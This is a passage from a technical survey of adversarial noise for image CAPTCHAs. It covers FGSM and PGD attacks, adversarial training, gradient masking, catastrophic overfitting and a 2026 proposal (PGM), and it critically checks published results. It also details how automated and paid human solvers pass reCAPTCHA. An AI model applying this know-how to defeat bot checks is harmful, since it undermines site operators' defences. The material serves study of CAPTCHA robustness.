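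*Robot Visions* (2026) measured how much retries help on Google's reCAPTCHA. A program running on local vision models attempted 500 real sessions, with up to 20 challenges in each. One type of challenge made up 67% of those it faced, and its model had been right on that type only 43.5% of the time in offline tests. The program still passed 92.6% of the sessions, with an average of about six challenges per session. It passed more than 85% of the sessions in which at least half of the challenges were of the harder type.

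An operator can get more protection from a partial reduction in a solver's success rate by limiting attempts. With three tries, a solver with a 30% success rate passes 66% of the time, and one with a 1% success rate passes 3% of the time. People who solve 88% of single challenges pass 99.8% of the time, so the limit hardly affects them. The limit works only if the operator can recognise that several attempts come from the same source, which again depends on something other than the picture.

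Stefan Savage, a computer scientist who has studied the market for CAPTCHA solving, argued in a reader comment on Krebs on Security (2012) that a solver's failures give the operator useful evidence. Savage put the success rate of new automated solvers at 25 to 30% and said the operator can respond to their failures by cheaply changing the CAPTCHA, which makes the investment in the solver worthless. On this view, a solver that still succeeds 30% of the time may not last long, because it fails seven challenges out of ten while people fail about one. advCAPTCHA automates part of this response by using the suspects' answers to decide what to change.

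#### The price of a human solver

Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, argue that one can judge a CAPTCHA in purely economic terms, by comparing the price of a solution with the value of what the CAPTCHA protects. If one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. Noise raises this cost by lowering p.

An attacker need not pay more per solved CAPTCHA than human solvers charge. Suppose an automated attempt costs a hundredth of a cent and a human-solving service charges a tenth of a cent per solution. Once the program's success rate falls below 10%, the attacker saves money by switching to people, and stronger noise no longer raises the cost. Shi and colleagues did not study paid human solvers and wrote that sites need a separate system against them.

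Solving services remain effective. *Broken Gates* (2026) tested seven of them, and all seven solved reCAPTCHA v2 every time, with average solving times between 7 and 132 seconds. Against reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors instead of giving them a puzzle, their average success rate was only 23%.

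## Networks trained on adversarial examples

In the aCAPTCHA tests, adversarial training helped LeNet more than the other defences did. Researchers have trained image classifiers on images generated with FGSM since 2014. At first they often overestimated the benefit, because they also used FGSM to test the trained networks. A network can classify 95% of FGSM images correctly and still misclassify every image that PGD produces.

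### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues describe adversarial training as one optimisation problem inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over pictures x and their correct answers y. The inner part is the attack, a search for the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. The outer part is training, which adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the attacked pictures. If the inner maximum is close to zero for a picture, no permitted change can make the network misclassify it.

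This guarantee depends on the true maximum, which is too hard to compute for a large network, so training has to use whatever an attack finds. PGD usually gets closer to the maximum than FGSM, but it makes training take several times as long.

Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM and kept the clean pictures in the training objective:

J̃(θ, x, y) = α · J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

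"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gave clean and FGSM pictures equal weight in the training loss (α = 0.5) and kept recomputing the adversarial noise as the network changed. On MNIST, this reduced a maxout network's error on FGSM pictures from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving the error at 86 to 90%. The adversarially trained network's average confidence in its wrong answers on FGSM pictures was still 81.4%.

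The error on clean digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to an average of 0.78% in a larger network. Later experiments on photographs mostly found that accuracy on clean images fell instead.

For a linear recogniser, FGSM finds exactly the noise that most increases the loss within the size limit, and adversarial training can reduce the damage by shrinking weights that contribute little to the classification. A deep network can also lower its loss on FGSM pictures without becoming robust, by changing its gradient so that FGSM produces less damaging noise.

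### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) extended adversarial training to ImageNet. They replaced half of the images in each training batch with adversarial versions. They also varied epsilon at random up to 16/255, because a network trained with a single epsilon was robust only to perturbations of that size.

Their main experiments used a one-step attack that targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. At an epsilon of 16/255, adversarial training raised Inception v3's accuracy under this attack from 29.5% to 73.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. But when they repeated the step, the adversarially trained network classified only 1.5% of the images correctly, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network.

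When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with FGSM, it did much better on the noisy pictures than on the clean ones. FGSM uses the correct answer to compute the noise, so the noise on a picture of a cat depends on the label "cat". A network that trains on many such pictures can learn to recognise the answer from the noise. They call this label leaking. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network classifies a picture correctly when the attack uses the true label, but incorrectly when the attack doesn't use it.

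The effect disappeared when they used repeated steps or an attack that does not use the true label. They therefore advise against testing robustness with ordinary FGSM. But *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even without true labels. In the networks it examined, the one-step direction lowered the loss for some small values of epsilon, which made the noisy pictures easier to classify.

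Label leaking could also be a problem for CAPTCHAs, because a solver trained on the site's labelled pictures might learn to read the answer from the operator's FGSM noise. Taking repeated steps towards a random wrong class, as DeepCAPTCHA does, should reduce this risk.

Mądry and colleagues compared three kinds of training on CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 8/255. The wide network's layers are ten times as wide as those of the small network. The table gives the percentage of pictures classified correctly.

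| Training | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Small | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | Small | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | Small | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained networks would rank far above the PGD-trained ones if they were tested only with FGSM. Under PGD, the FGSM-trained networks do worse than the networks with no adversarial training. Both FGSM-trained networks score higher on FGSM pictures than on clean ones, which suggests label leaking.

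PGD training lowers accuracy on clean images by 8 percentage points for the wide network and 13 for the small one. On MNIST, very small networks trained against PGD learned nothing useful and gave the same answer for every image.

### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain why a network trained on one-step noise can remain vulnerable. The training loss can become low in two ways. Either no permitted change raises the loss much, or harmful changes still exist and the one-step attack no longer finds them:

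J(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y)

The training loss is low in both cases, so it does not show which one has occurred. In the second case, called gradient masking, the model is still easy to fool, but its local gradient is a poor guide for the attack.

#### A one-dimensional example

Suppose an attacker can change a picture in only one way, by an amount d between −1 and 1, and the loss rises by

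−d + 10 · max(0, d − 0.5)

| d | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.75 | 4 |

At d = 0 the slope is −1, so the loss rises as d decreases. FGSM therefore moves to d = −1, where the loss is 1 higher. At d = 1 the loss would be 4 higher, but the slope at 0 does not reflect the sharp upturn beyond 0.5.

PGD fails in the same way if it starts at 0. With a step size of 0.25, it moves to −0.25, −0.5, −0.75 and −1, and clipping keeps it there. More steps do not help because the slope is −1 along the whole path.

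A random start above 0.5 does help. At d = 0.6 the slope is 9, so PGD moves to 0.85 and then to 1, where the loss has risen by 4. If all starting points between −1 and 1 are equally likely, a quarter lie above 0.5. Ten random starts then have a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of finding the larger rise.

#### Masking in ImageNet networks

Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. A one-step attack with an epsilon of 16/256 made the network misclassify 26.6% of the pictures. Using half of the permitted change for a random step and the other half for a gradient step raised the error rate to 64.8%.

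Two gradient steps produced an error rate of only 58.3% on the adversarially trained network, lower than a random step followed by a gradient step. On an ordinary Inception v3, two gradient steps were more effective, producing an error rate of 86.3%, compared with 80.0% when the first step was random. The trained network's gradients were also larger on average than the ordinary network's, so its resistance did not come from a flat loss.

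Noise computed on other networks got around the masking. Noise from Inception v4 fooled the trained network on 36.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.6% for noise from the trained network's own gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 results showed a slight sign of this. Their adversarially trained network had an error of 19.6% with noise computed on their original network, compared with 17.9% with noise computed on the trained network itself.

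Noise from the trained network was also less effective against other networks. It fooled an ordinary Inception v4 on 31.1% of the pictures, compared with 39.2% for noise from an ordinary Inception v3. A CAPTCHA operator should therefore be wary of using a one-step-trained network as a surrogate. Masked gradients give a solver little protection if the operator computes the noise on another network.

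Tramèr and colleagues developed ensemble adversarial training to avoid masking. The noise added to the training pictures is computed on other, fixed networks, so the network being trained cannot weaken it by changing its own gradient. *A blessing in disguise* uses the same name for a different method.

For Inception ResNet v2, a related network, ensemble training lowered the highest error under transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%. Error on clean images was about 20% with or without it. The network was still vulnerable to multi-step attacks by an attacker with access to its weights.

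#### Defences that only hide the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", a form of gradient masking that comes from the design of the defence. Some used operations with no useful gradient, some made random changes to the picture or the network, and others used such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of the seven and partly broke the other.

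One of the broken defences was thermometer encoding, which Shi and colleagues later tried on LeNet. Without adversarial training, the accuracy of thermometer encoding on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% under attack. To attack operations with no useful gradient, Athalye and colleagues ran the defence normally but used a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. *A blessing in disguise* handles binarisation in the same way. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues did not rely on hidden gradients and kept an accuracy of 47%.

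Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

- A one-step attack works better than repeated steps.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the noise still fails on some pictures.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger epsilon does not make the attack more successful.

A network can have masked gradients without showing all of these signs. The one-dimensional example does not show the first sign because FGSM and PGD from 0 end at the same point.

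### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained with a one-step attack can become robust at first and then suddenly fall to zero accuracy under PGD, while still resisting the attack used in training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked the collapse in a network training on CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 8/255. Around the 23rd pass through the training images, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so FGSM had been a good substitute for the stronger attack.

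They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at a picture and the gradient at a random point nearby. It is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Within one pass, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. FGSM relies on the gradient's signs staying the same across the permitted range, which they no longer did after the collapse.

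Gradient alignment can also collapse in shallow networks. In a network with a single layer of four filters, one filter became an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, gradient alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 25 batches and found that the collapse took only 75 batches. Accuracy on clean pictures went up during the collapse. A test with three PGD steps then measured 86% robust accuracy, although ten steps could fool the network on nearly every picture. Even a multi-step test can therefore miss the collapse if it uses too few steps.

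Pan also kept a running average of the weights, and this average stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but reduced robustness by 69 to 77%. Training does not undo the damage because the damage barely changes the training loss.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) offers another explanation, that the network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. This is compatible with Pan's account, which describes how the weights move. Neither explanation reliably predicts when a collapse will begin.

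### Making one-step training work

#### Random starts

Wong and colleagues added a random start to FGSM training. They draw a change η at random from the permitted range, compute the gradient at x + η, take one step of size α and clip the total:

δ = Clip(η + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x + η, y)))

These are their results on CIFAR-10, for an epsilon of 8/255 and a test with 50 PGD steps from each of ten random starts.

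| Training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original picture | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| PGD with seven steps | – | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 min |

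With the right step size, a random start recovered most of the robustness of PGD training in less than a fifth of the time.

Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by exposing the network to more varied noise. Plain FGSM changes every pixel by the full epsilon, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the suggestion by forcing PGD training noise to change every pixel by the full epsilon too. The network's robust accuracy was 50.6%, about the same as the 50.5% from ordinary PGD training, so this variety was not essential.

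Their own explanation is that a random start makes the noise smaller. Part of the step often cancels the random change, and clipping removes any change beyond epsilon. With an epsilon of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, the typical change per pixel is about 7/255. When they stopped training before any collapse, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 gave 45.4% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% from random starts. This also explains why the step of 16/255 in the table failed, because a step that large moves every pixel to the limit wherever it starts.

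Random starts therefore help less in training than the one-dimensional example might suggest. In that example, a random start lets PGD find the larger rise in loss. In one-step training on CIFAR-10, its main benefit was to keep the noise small enough for the linear approximation to work. With the recommended step size, this prevented the collapse up to an epsilon of 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%.

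#### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss when nearby gradients point in different directions:

1 − cos(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y), ∇ₓJ(θ, x + η, y))

In the one-dimensional example, the slope is −1 at the starting point and 9 beyond 0.5. These slopes have opposite signs, so for points beyond 0.5 the cosine is −1 and the penalty is 2. A quarter of random points lie there, which makes the average penalty 0.5. A linear loss would have no penalty, so lowering the penalty makes the loss closer to linear within the permitted range and FGSM more reliable.

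GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every epsilon tested, up to 32/255. But training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM, because GradAlign's penalty requires differentiating through a gradient. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared over twenty training methods under the same conditions. GradAlign took 5,612 seconds and plain FGSM took 1,996. PGD, the method GradAlign was meant to replace, took 6,954 seconds, so GradAlign needed only about a fifth less time.

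#### Newer methods

More recent methods take less time than PGD training and come closer to its robust accuracy. LIET, one of the best single-step methods in Pan and Yao's comparison, removes label information during training. It reached a robust accuracy of 49.99% in 2,605 seconds. PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.49% in 7,027 seconds.

Pan uses the running average of the weights as a backup. After each pass through the training pictures, the program tests the network's robustness with PGD on separate pictures and resets the weights to their average if robustness has dropped too far. On CIFAR-10, the underlying training method collapsed in half of its runs without the reset and in none with it. Robust accuracy with the reset reached 50.45%. The reset does not keep plain FGSM training from failing, where the average eventually deteriorates too.

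These methods still use PGD, but less of it. Pan needs it to decide when to reset the weights, and Pan and Yao use it to choose which version of each network to keep. Plain FGSM training still scores 37% in their comparison because they can keep a version from before the collapse.

#### Characters and photographs

One-step training tolerates much larger noise on MNIST than on photographs. With random starts and an epsilon of 0.3, Wong and colleagues' network classified 88.8% of the digits correctly under PGD, compared with 89.9% for a PGD-trained network. On CIFAR-10, one-step training with random starts already failed at an epsilon of 10/255, or about 0.04.

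Digits are easier because thresholding removes most of the noise. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their PGD-trained MNIST network had learned to threshold its input.

Text CAPTCHAs on plain backgrounds resemble MNIST in this respect, so one-step training may be enough for a solver that reads them. Textured or coloured backgrounds are probably harder. The CAPTCHA studies by Kwon and Shao and their colleagues used noise of 0.1 to 0.15 per pixel, well above the level at which random starts failed on CIFAR-10.

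### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench is a public ranking of image classifiers by their accuracy under attack. The table shows selected entries for CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 8/255, as of April 2026.

| Network | Year of publication | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | – | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| PGD training, Mądry and colleagues | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| FGSM with random starts, Wong and colleagues | 2020 | 83.34% | 43.21% |
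| GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 2020 | 79.84% | 43.93% |
| Best entry without extra or synthetic pictures | 2024 | 86.10% | 58.09% |
| Top entry | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The top entry is a very large network trained with 300 million synthetic pictures. Its robust accuracy is almost 30 percentage points higher than that of the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, but it still fails on more than a quarter of the test pictures.

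#### The attacks used for evaluation

RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts a picture as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and a third looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square patches and keeps those that push the network closer to a wrong answer. It uses only the network's outputs, so a masked gradient cannot mislead it. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes AutoAttack as widely accepted.

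AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. One network on the RobustBench list had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its design lowered this to 73.10%. Another, with an unusual activation function, fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when the evaluators restarted Square Attack 30 times. RobustBench therefore lists the lowest known accuracy alongside the AutoAttack result.

FGSM remains useful for comparison with stronger attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing program, includes it alongside PGD and several other methods. The program first checks for gradient masking, partly by comparing white-box and black-box results, and then tests the network using several measures of noise size.

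A network can resist one kind of noise and fail on another, so testing with several measures matters. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against noise limited by the maximum norm. The network also seemed to resist noise limited by Euclidean length, but only because its learned thresholds masked the gradient. An attack that used no gradients showed that it was much more vulnerable to this noise than it had seemed.

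#### The cost in clean accuracy

The top RobustBench entry is only 1.1 percentage points less accurate on clean pictures than the standard network in the table. This gap understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the standard network is much smaller and did not train on the synthetic pictures. The best entry without extra data is 8.7 points less accurate than the standard network. *VanillaBench* makes a fairer comparison by looking up the ordinary accuracy of each robust network's architecture.

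Pan and Yao add that huge synthetic training sets can make training and test pictures less distinct from each other, which may make a network seem more robust than it is. They used no extra data and trained every method on the same small network. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, the method with the highest accuracy on clean pictures scored 66.8% on them but had a robust accuracy of only 18.8%.

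RobustBench measures how well a network resists an attacker who has its weights, but a CAPTCHA operator usually doesn't have the solver's weights. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and 50.0% under seven PGD steps computed on its own gradient. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the noise came from a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when it came from an ordinarily trained version of the same network. At this epsilon, noise from an ordinary surrogate would hardly have affected a solver trained this way.

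## A 2026 redesign of the sign step for image CAPTCHAs

As image classifiers become more robust, an operator needs stronger noise to mislead them, and that noise is more visible to users. Litman and Hajaj tried to make it less visible by modifying DeepCAPTCHA's immutable noise, which repeats a targeted sign step until the network misclassifies the image even after median filtering. Their version changes pixels with larger gradients more. It also chooses the deceiving class by how easily the network confuses it with the right one, whereas DeepCAPTCHA picks it at random.

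In their results, "FGSM" means DeepCAPTCHA's repeated, targeted step.

### Larger changes for larger gradients

Litman and Hajaj object that the sign operator treats large and small gradients alike. Nearly every pixel changes by the full amount, including many that hardly affect the classifier's answer. Their Precise Gradient Method (PGM) first divides the gradient by its largest absolute value:

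N = ∇J(I, d) / max |∇J(I, d)|

Here J(I, d) is the loss for picture I and deceiving class d. The most influential pixel gets a value of 1 or −1, and the others fall in between. A second term, the noise spread, is largest where N is close to zero:

S = sign(N) − N

The new picture is

I′ = I − (ε · N + εₛ · S)

where εₛ sets the strength of the spread. Substituting S gives

ε · N + εₛ · S = εₛ · sign(N) + (ε − εₛ) · N

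If εₛ equals ε, the second part is zero and PGM is exactly the sign step. If εₛ is 0, the step is proportional to the gradient. In between, every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by at least εₛ and at most ε, so PGM still changes nearly every pixel, but most of them by less than the sign step does. Litman and Hajaj do not give their value of εₛ, so it is unclear how close their method is to the sign step.

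Suppose a picture has four pixels, ε is 0.02 and εₛ is 0.005. The last three columns show how much each method subtracts.

| Gradient | N | Sign step | N alone | PGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| −4 | −0.5 | −0.0200 | −0.0100 | −0.0125 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.0200 | 0.0025 | 0.0069 |
| −0.2 | −0.025 | −0.0200 | −0.0005 | −0.0054 |

By the linear approximation, the sign step lowers the loss for the deceiving class by 0.264 and PGM lowers it by 0.218. PGM has 83% of the sign step's effect, with noise that has 63% of the Euclidean length. The sign step is the most efficient use of noise if the limit is on the change to each pixel, but a step along the gradient is more efficient if the limit is on Euclidean length.

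*Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2021) had already kept the gradient's magnitudes by multiplying the gradient by a scale factor instead of taking its sign. One version chooses the factor so that the result has the same length as the sign step. The other picks the factor from the sorted values of 1/|gᵢ|, and picking the smallest gives N. The new part of PGM is therefore the spread term.

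Cheng and colleagues tested their noise on networks they had not used to compute it. Noise computed on Inception v3 misled Inception v4 on 29.4% of pictures with repeated sign steps, 41.9% with the first version and 48.7% with the second. The best factor for ordinary networks was well away from the extreme that gives N. Before clipping, it moved just over half of the pixel values at least as far as a sign step would.

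Litman and Hajaj write that this method did worse than PGM in initial tests, but they give no figures. Their formula for it leaves out the factor that would make its step as long as the sign step. Without that factor, the step would be about 388 times too short on a 224 by 224 pixel colour image. If they tested the method in that form, the comparison was unfair.

#### The median filter

The spread term is meant to make the noise harder to filter out. Litman and Hajaj report a "filter success rate", apparently the percentage of noisy pictures that the network classifies correctly after a median filter. It was 3.97 for FGSM, 14.07 for N alone and 3.07 for N with the spread term. N puts most of the noise on a few pixels, where a median filter can easily remove it. The spread term adds weaker noise around those pixels, which probably shifts the median in each filter window.

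All three rates are far below the 60.8% that Osadchy and colleagues found for one-step FGSM, which is consistent with the "FGSM" here being a repeated, targeted attack. They still exceed DeepCAPTCHA's 1.5% limit, so the operator would have to strengthen the noise in some pictures.

### Choosing the deceiving class

In one of Litman and Hajaj's examples, making a network classify a Shetland sheepdog as a sea lion took 175 iterations and an ε of 0.145. Making it classify the same dog as a hognose snake took 76 iterations and an ε of 0.025. Drawing the target class at random could produce either one.

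Earlier work had found similar differences. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reported that other handwritten digits are hard to turn into a 1 or a 7 and easy to turn into a 0, 8 or 9. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), an attack that could query the target network made it choose the second most likely class for every test photograph, using 1.02 queries on average. For the least likely class, the attack succeeded 97% of the time and needed 2.20 queries.

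Litman and Hajaj propose two ways to choose a class. The first, the Class Relations Network, is a lookup table of classes that a classifier confuses, built from its five most likely classes for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. For each true class, the table records the 20 classes that appear most often in these top fives, and the operator uses the tenth. For the tench, a freshwater fish, the tenth entry is the axolotl.

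The second, Distance-Based Target, ranks the classes by their probabilities for each picture. The operator picks the class a fixed number of places below the top one, typically ten. On MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, the average number of iterations rose from 1.42 at distance 1 to 2.11 at distance 10 and 3.42 at distance 100. On ViT-B/16, a transformer, it rose from 1.66 at distance 1 to 4.09 at distance 10, but only to 4.62 at distance 100.

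Rank is an imperfect guide to difficulty even on MobileNetV2. Random classes took 3.18 iterations, fewer than classes at distance 100, even though about nine in ten random classes rank lower than the classes at that distance.

A class that is easy to reach may also be useless for a CAPTCHA. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues examined 289,244 adversarial images that had transferred to another network in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021). In 71% of cases, the wrong answer was among the five most likely classes for the clean photograph. When the photograph showed a canine, the wrong answer was another canine about 85% of the time.

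Mistaking one kind of dog for another would not stop a solver that only has to find another dog. Ozbulak and colleagues group 130 ImageNet classes as canines, so the tenth most likely class for a photograph of a dog may well be another kind of dog. The operator would have to exclude every target class that still leads to the right answer, and these are often the easiest targets. Litman and Hajaj did not test how often a misled network would still choose the right answer in a challenge.

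### Noise and iterations on six networks

Litman and Hajaj tested both ideas on two MobileNets, two EfficientNets, ResNet50 and ViT-B/16, using ImageNet photographs. They started with an ε of 0.005 and, by their description, raised it by the same amount at each iteration. The table shows averages for three of the networks, including the Euclidean (L2) length of the noise.

| Network | Deceiving class | Iterations, FGSM | Iterations, PGM | L2, FGSM | L2, PGM |
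|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | Random | 3.18 | 2.64 | 24.05 | 16.96 |
| MobileNetV2 | Dataset confusions | 1.79 | 1.55 | 18.32 | 12.44 |
| MobileNetV2 | Distance 10 | 2.11 | 1.64 | 20.45 | 14.07 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Random | 6.61 | 5.38 | 67.70 | 47.17 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Dataset confusions | 4.12 | 3.27 | 54.62 | 35.44 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Distance 10 | 3.21 | 2.48 | 58.21 | 39.02 |
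| ViT-B/16 | Random | 5.10 | 4.08 | 42.71 | 31.54 |
| ViT-B/16 | Dataset confusions | 3.27 | 2.65 | 33.28 | 24.79 |
| ViT-B/16 | Distance 10 | 3.62 | 2.89 | 36.02 | 26.91 |

PGM shortened the noise by 25 to 35% in every comparison, across all six networks. On EfficientNet-B4, PGM and dataset confusions together cut it almost in half, from 67.70 to 35.44.

Some of this gain may come from the coarse schedule. When the network is fooled after three or four large steps, the last step has probably added more noise than necessary. PGM changes most pixels less, so it overshoots less. Smaller sign steps might narrow the gap, but Litman and Hajaj did not try them.

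PGM's lower iteration counts are harder to explain. If εₛ is smaller than ε, the linear approximation predicts that a sign step of the same ε makes at least as much progress as a PGM step. The approximation may fail over steps this large. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points to simple convex problems on which sign steps never converge to the optimum, and Cheng and colleagues show how they can oscillate around it. But without the value of εₛ, one cannot rule out that the two methods took steps of different sizes.

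The results for ViT-B/16 are also inconsistent. In the table that compares FGSM with PGM, FGSM takes 5.10 iterations with random classes and PGM takes 4.08, a reduction of 20%. In the table that compares dataset confusions with random classes, FGSM takes 4.59 iterations with random classes and PGM takes 4.50, a reduction of 2%. Litman and Hajaj do not explain the difference, so PGM may speed up the attack on this network considerably or hardly at all.

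#### Is the noise easier on people?

Litman and Hajaj describe their pictures as cleaner and easier for people, but they report no user study. A perturbation's shorter Euclidean length is weak evidence for that claim, because *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found in a behavioural study that no pixel p-norm, including Euclidean length and the maximum norm, matches how people perceive changes to a picture.

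The remaining noise may also be easy to see. If MobileNetV2's pictures were 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, the noise lengths for random classes would correspond to a typical change of about 16 brightness levels out of 255 with FGSM and 11 with PGM. Of the five image-recognition CAPTCHAs that Zhang and colleagues survey, three, including DeepCAPTCHA, come with tests on people.

### Five phases of retraining

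Litman and Hajaj then retrained MobileNetV2 in five phases, adding 10,000 newly perturbed pictures each time. In each phase, they measured how many iterations it took to make the network misclassify pictures again. They also tracked its performance on clean photographs using AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random picture of a given class above a random picture of something else. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

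| Deceiving class | Iterations, phase 1 | Iterations, phase 5 | Clean AUC before retraining | Clean AUC after phase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.87 | 62.22 | 0.971 | 0.945 |
| Dataset confusions | 38.00 | 44.52 | 0.971 | 0.947 |
| Ranked by probability | 21.30 | 23.77 | 0.971 | 0.950 |

The number of iterations rose by 45% with random classes but only by 12% with ranked ones. Litman and Hajaj conclude that ranked classes keep the attack efficient against a hardened classifier, and that the classifier loses some performance on clean pictures when retrained. That loss looks small, although AUC does not directly measure how many more pictures the network gets wrong. It might still be acceptable in a solver that mainly receives noisy challenges.

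The starting iteration counts do not match the earlier results. With random classes, MobileNetV2 took 3.18 iterations in the first experiments and 42.87 in phase 1. With ranked classes, it took 2.11 and 21.3. The first experiments may count increases in ε, while the retraining experiment may count single gradient steps. In the sheepdog example, the attack took 175 iterations, but its ε of 0.145 is only 29 increments of 0.005, so ε cannot have risen at every iteration.

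The conclusion changes if both experiments count the same thing, because the first phase of retraining would have made the network about ten times as hard to mislead with ranked classes. Most of the improvement would have come before the nearly flat results.

Ranked classes may also stay easy because they need less noise, which makes them milder examples for a network to train on. This would help the operator only if the solver's owner trained on nothing else. An owner could add PGD noise or pictures with random targets, and the experiment does not test a network trained on one kind of noise against another kind.

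The iteration count measures how much computation an operator needs to make fresh noise when they have the retrained network's weights, and that amount remains small. It does not measure how many of the site's pictures the retrained network would solve if the operator had only an older or different model.

### Solvers the operator cannot inspect

These experiments tested all of the noise on the network that had produced it. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, measured how much such results can overstate an attack's effectiveness on other networks. With an epsilon of 16/255, ten steps of I-FGSM on ResNet50 misled that network on 99.6% of images, but MobileNetV2 on only 33.6% and a vision transformer on 7.5%. A single FGSM step misled ResNet50 less often, at 49.2%, but the other two more often, at 48.2% and 11.9%.

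Noise designed to make a classifier choose a particular class transfers even less reliably. Wang and colleagues ran targeted attacks for 300 steps on ResNet50. With one of the better methods, MobileNetV2 chose the intended class for 62.9% of pictures and the transformer for 21.6%. Protecting a CAPTCHA is easier because almost any wrong class will do.

Stopping early may make transfer worse. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes research in which targeted I-FGSM, combined with simple additions, transferred well when run for enough iterations, whereas earlier tests had stopped after a few. Litman and Hajaj treat a low iteration count as an advantage, but an operator who faces an unknown solver may do better to continue after the surrogate misclassifies the image, as Shi and colleagues did with the photographs in aCAPTCHA. The extra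 steps would add back some of the visible noise that PGM avoids.

Like Cheng and colleagues' method, PGM keeps part of the gradient's magnitude, so their results give some reason to expect that it would transfer better than repeated sign steps. Litman and Hajaj did not test this on an unseen classifier, nor did they test a vision-language model, the kind of solver that PGD noise hardly affected in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*.

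## A 2026 simulation of a solver that retrains after each attack

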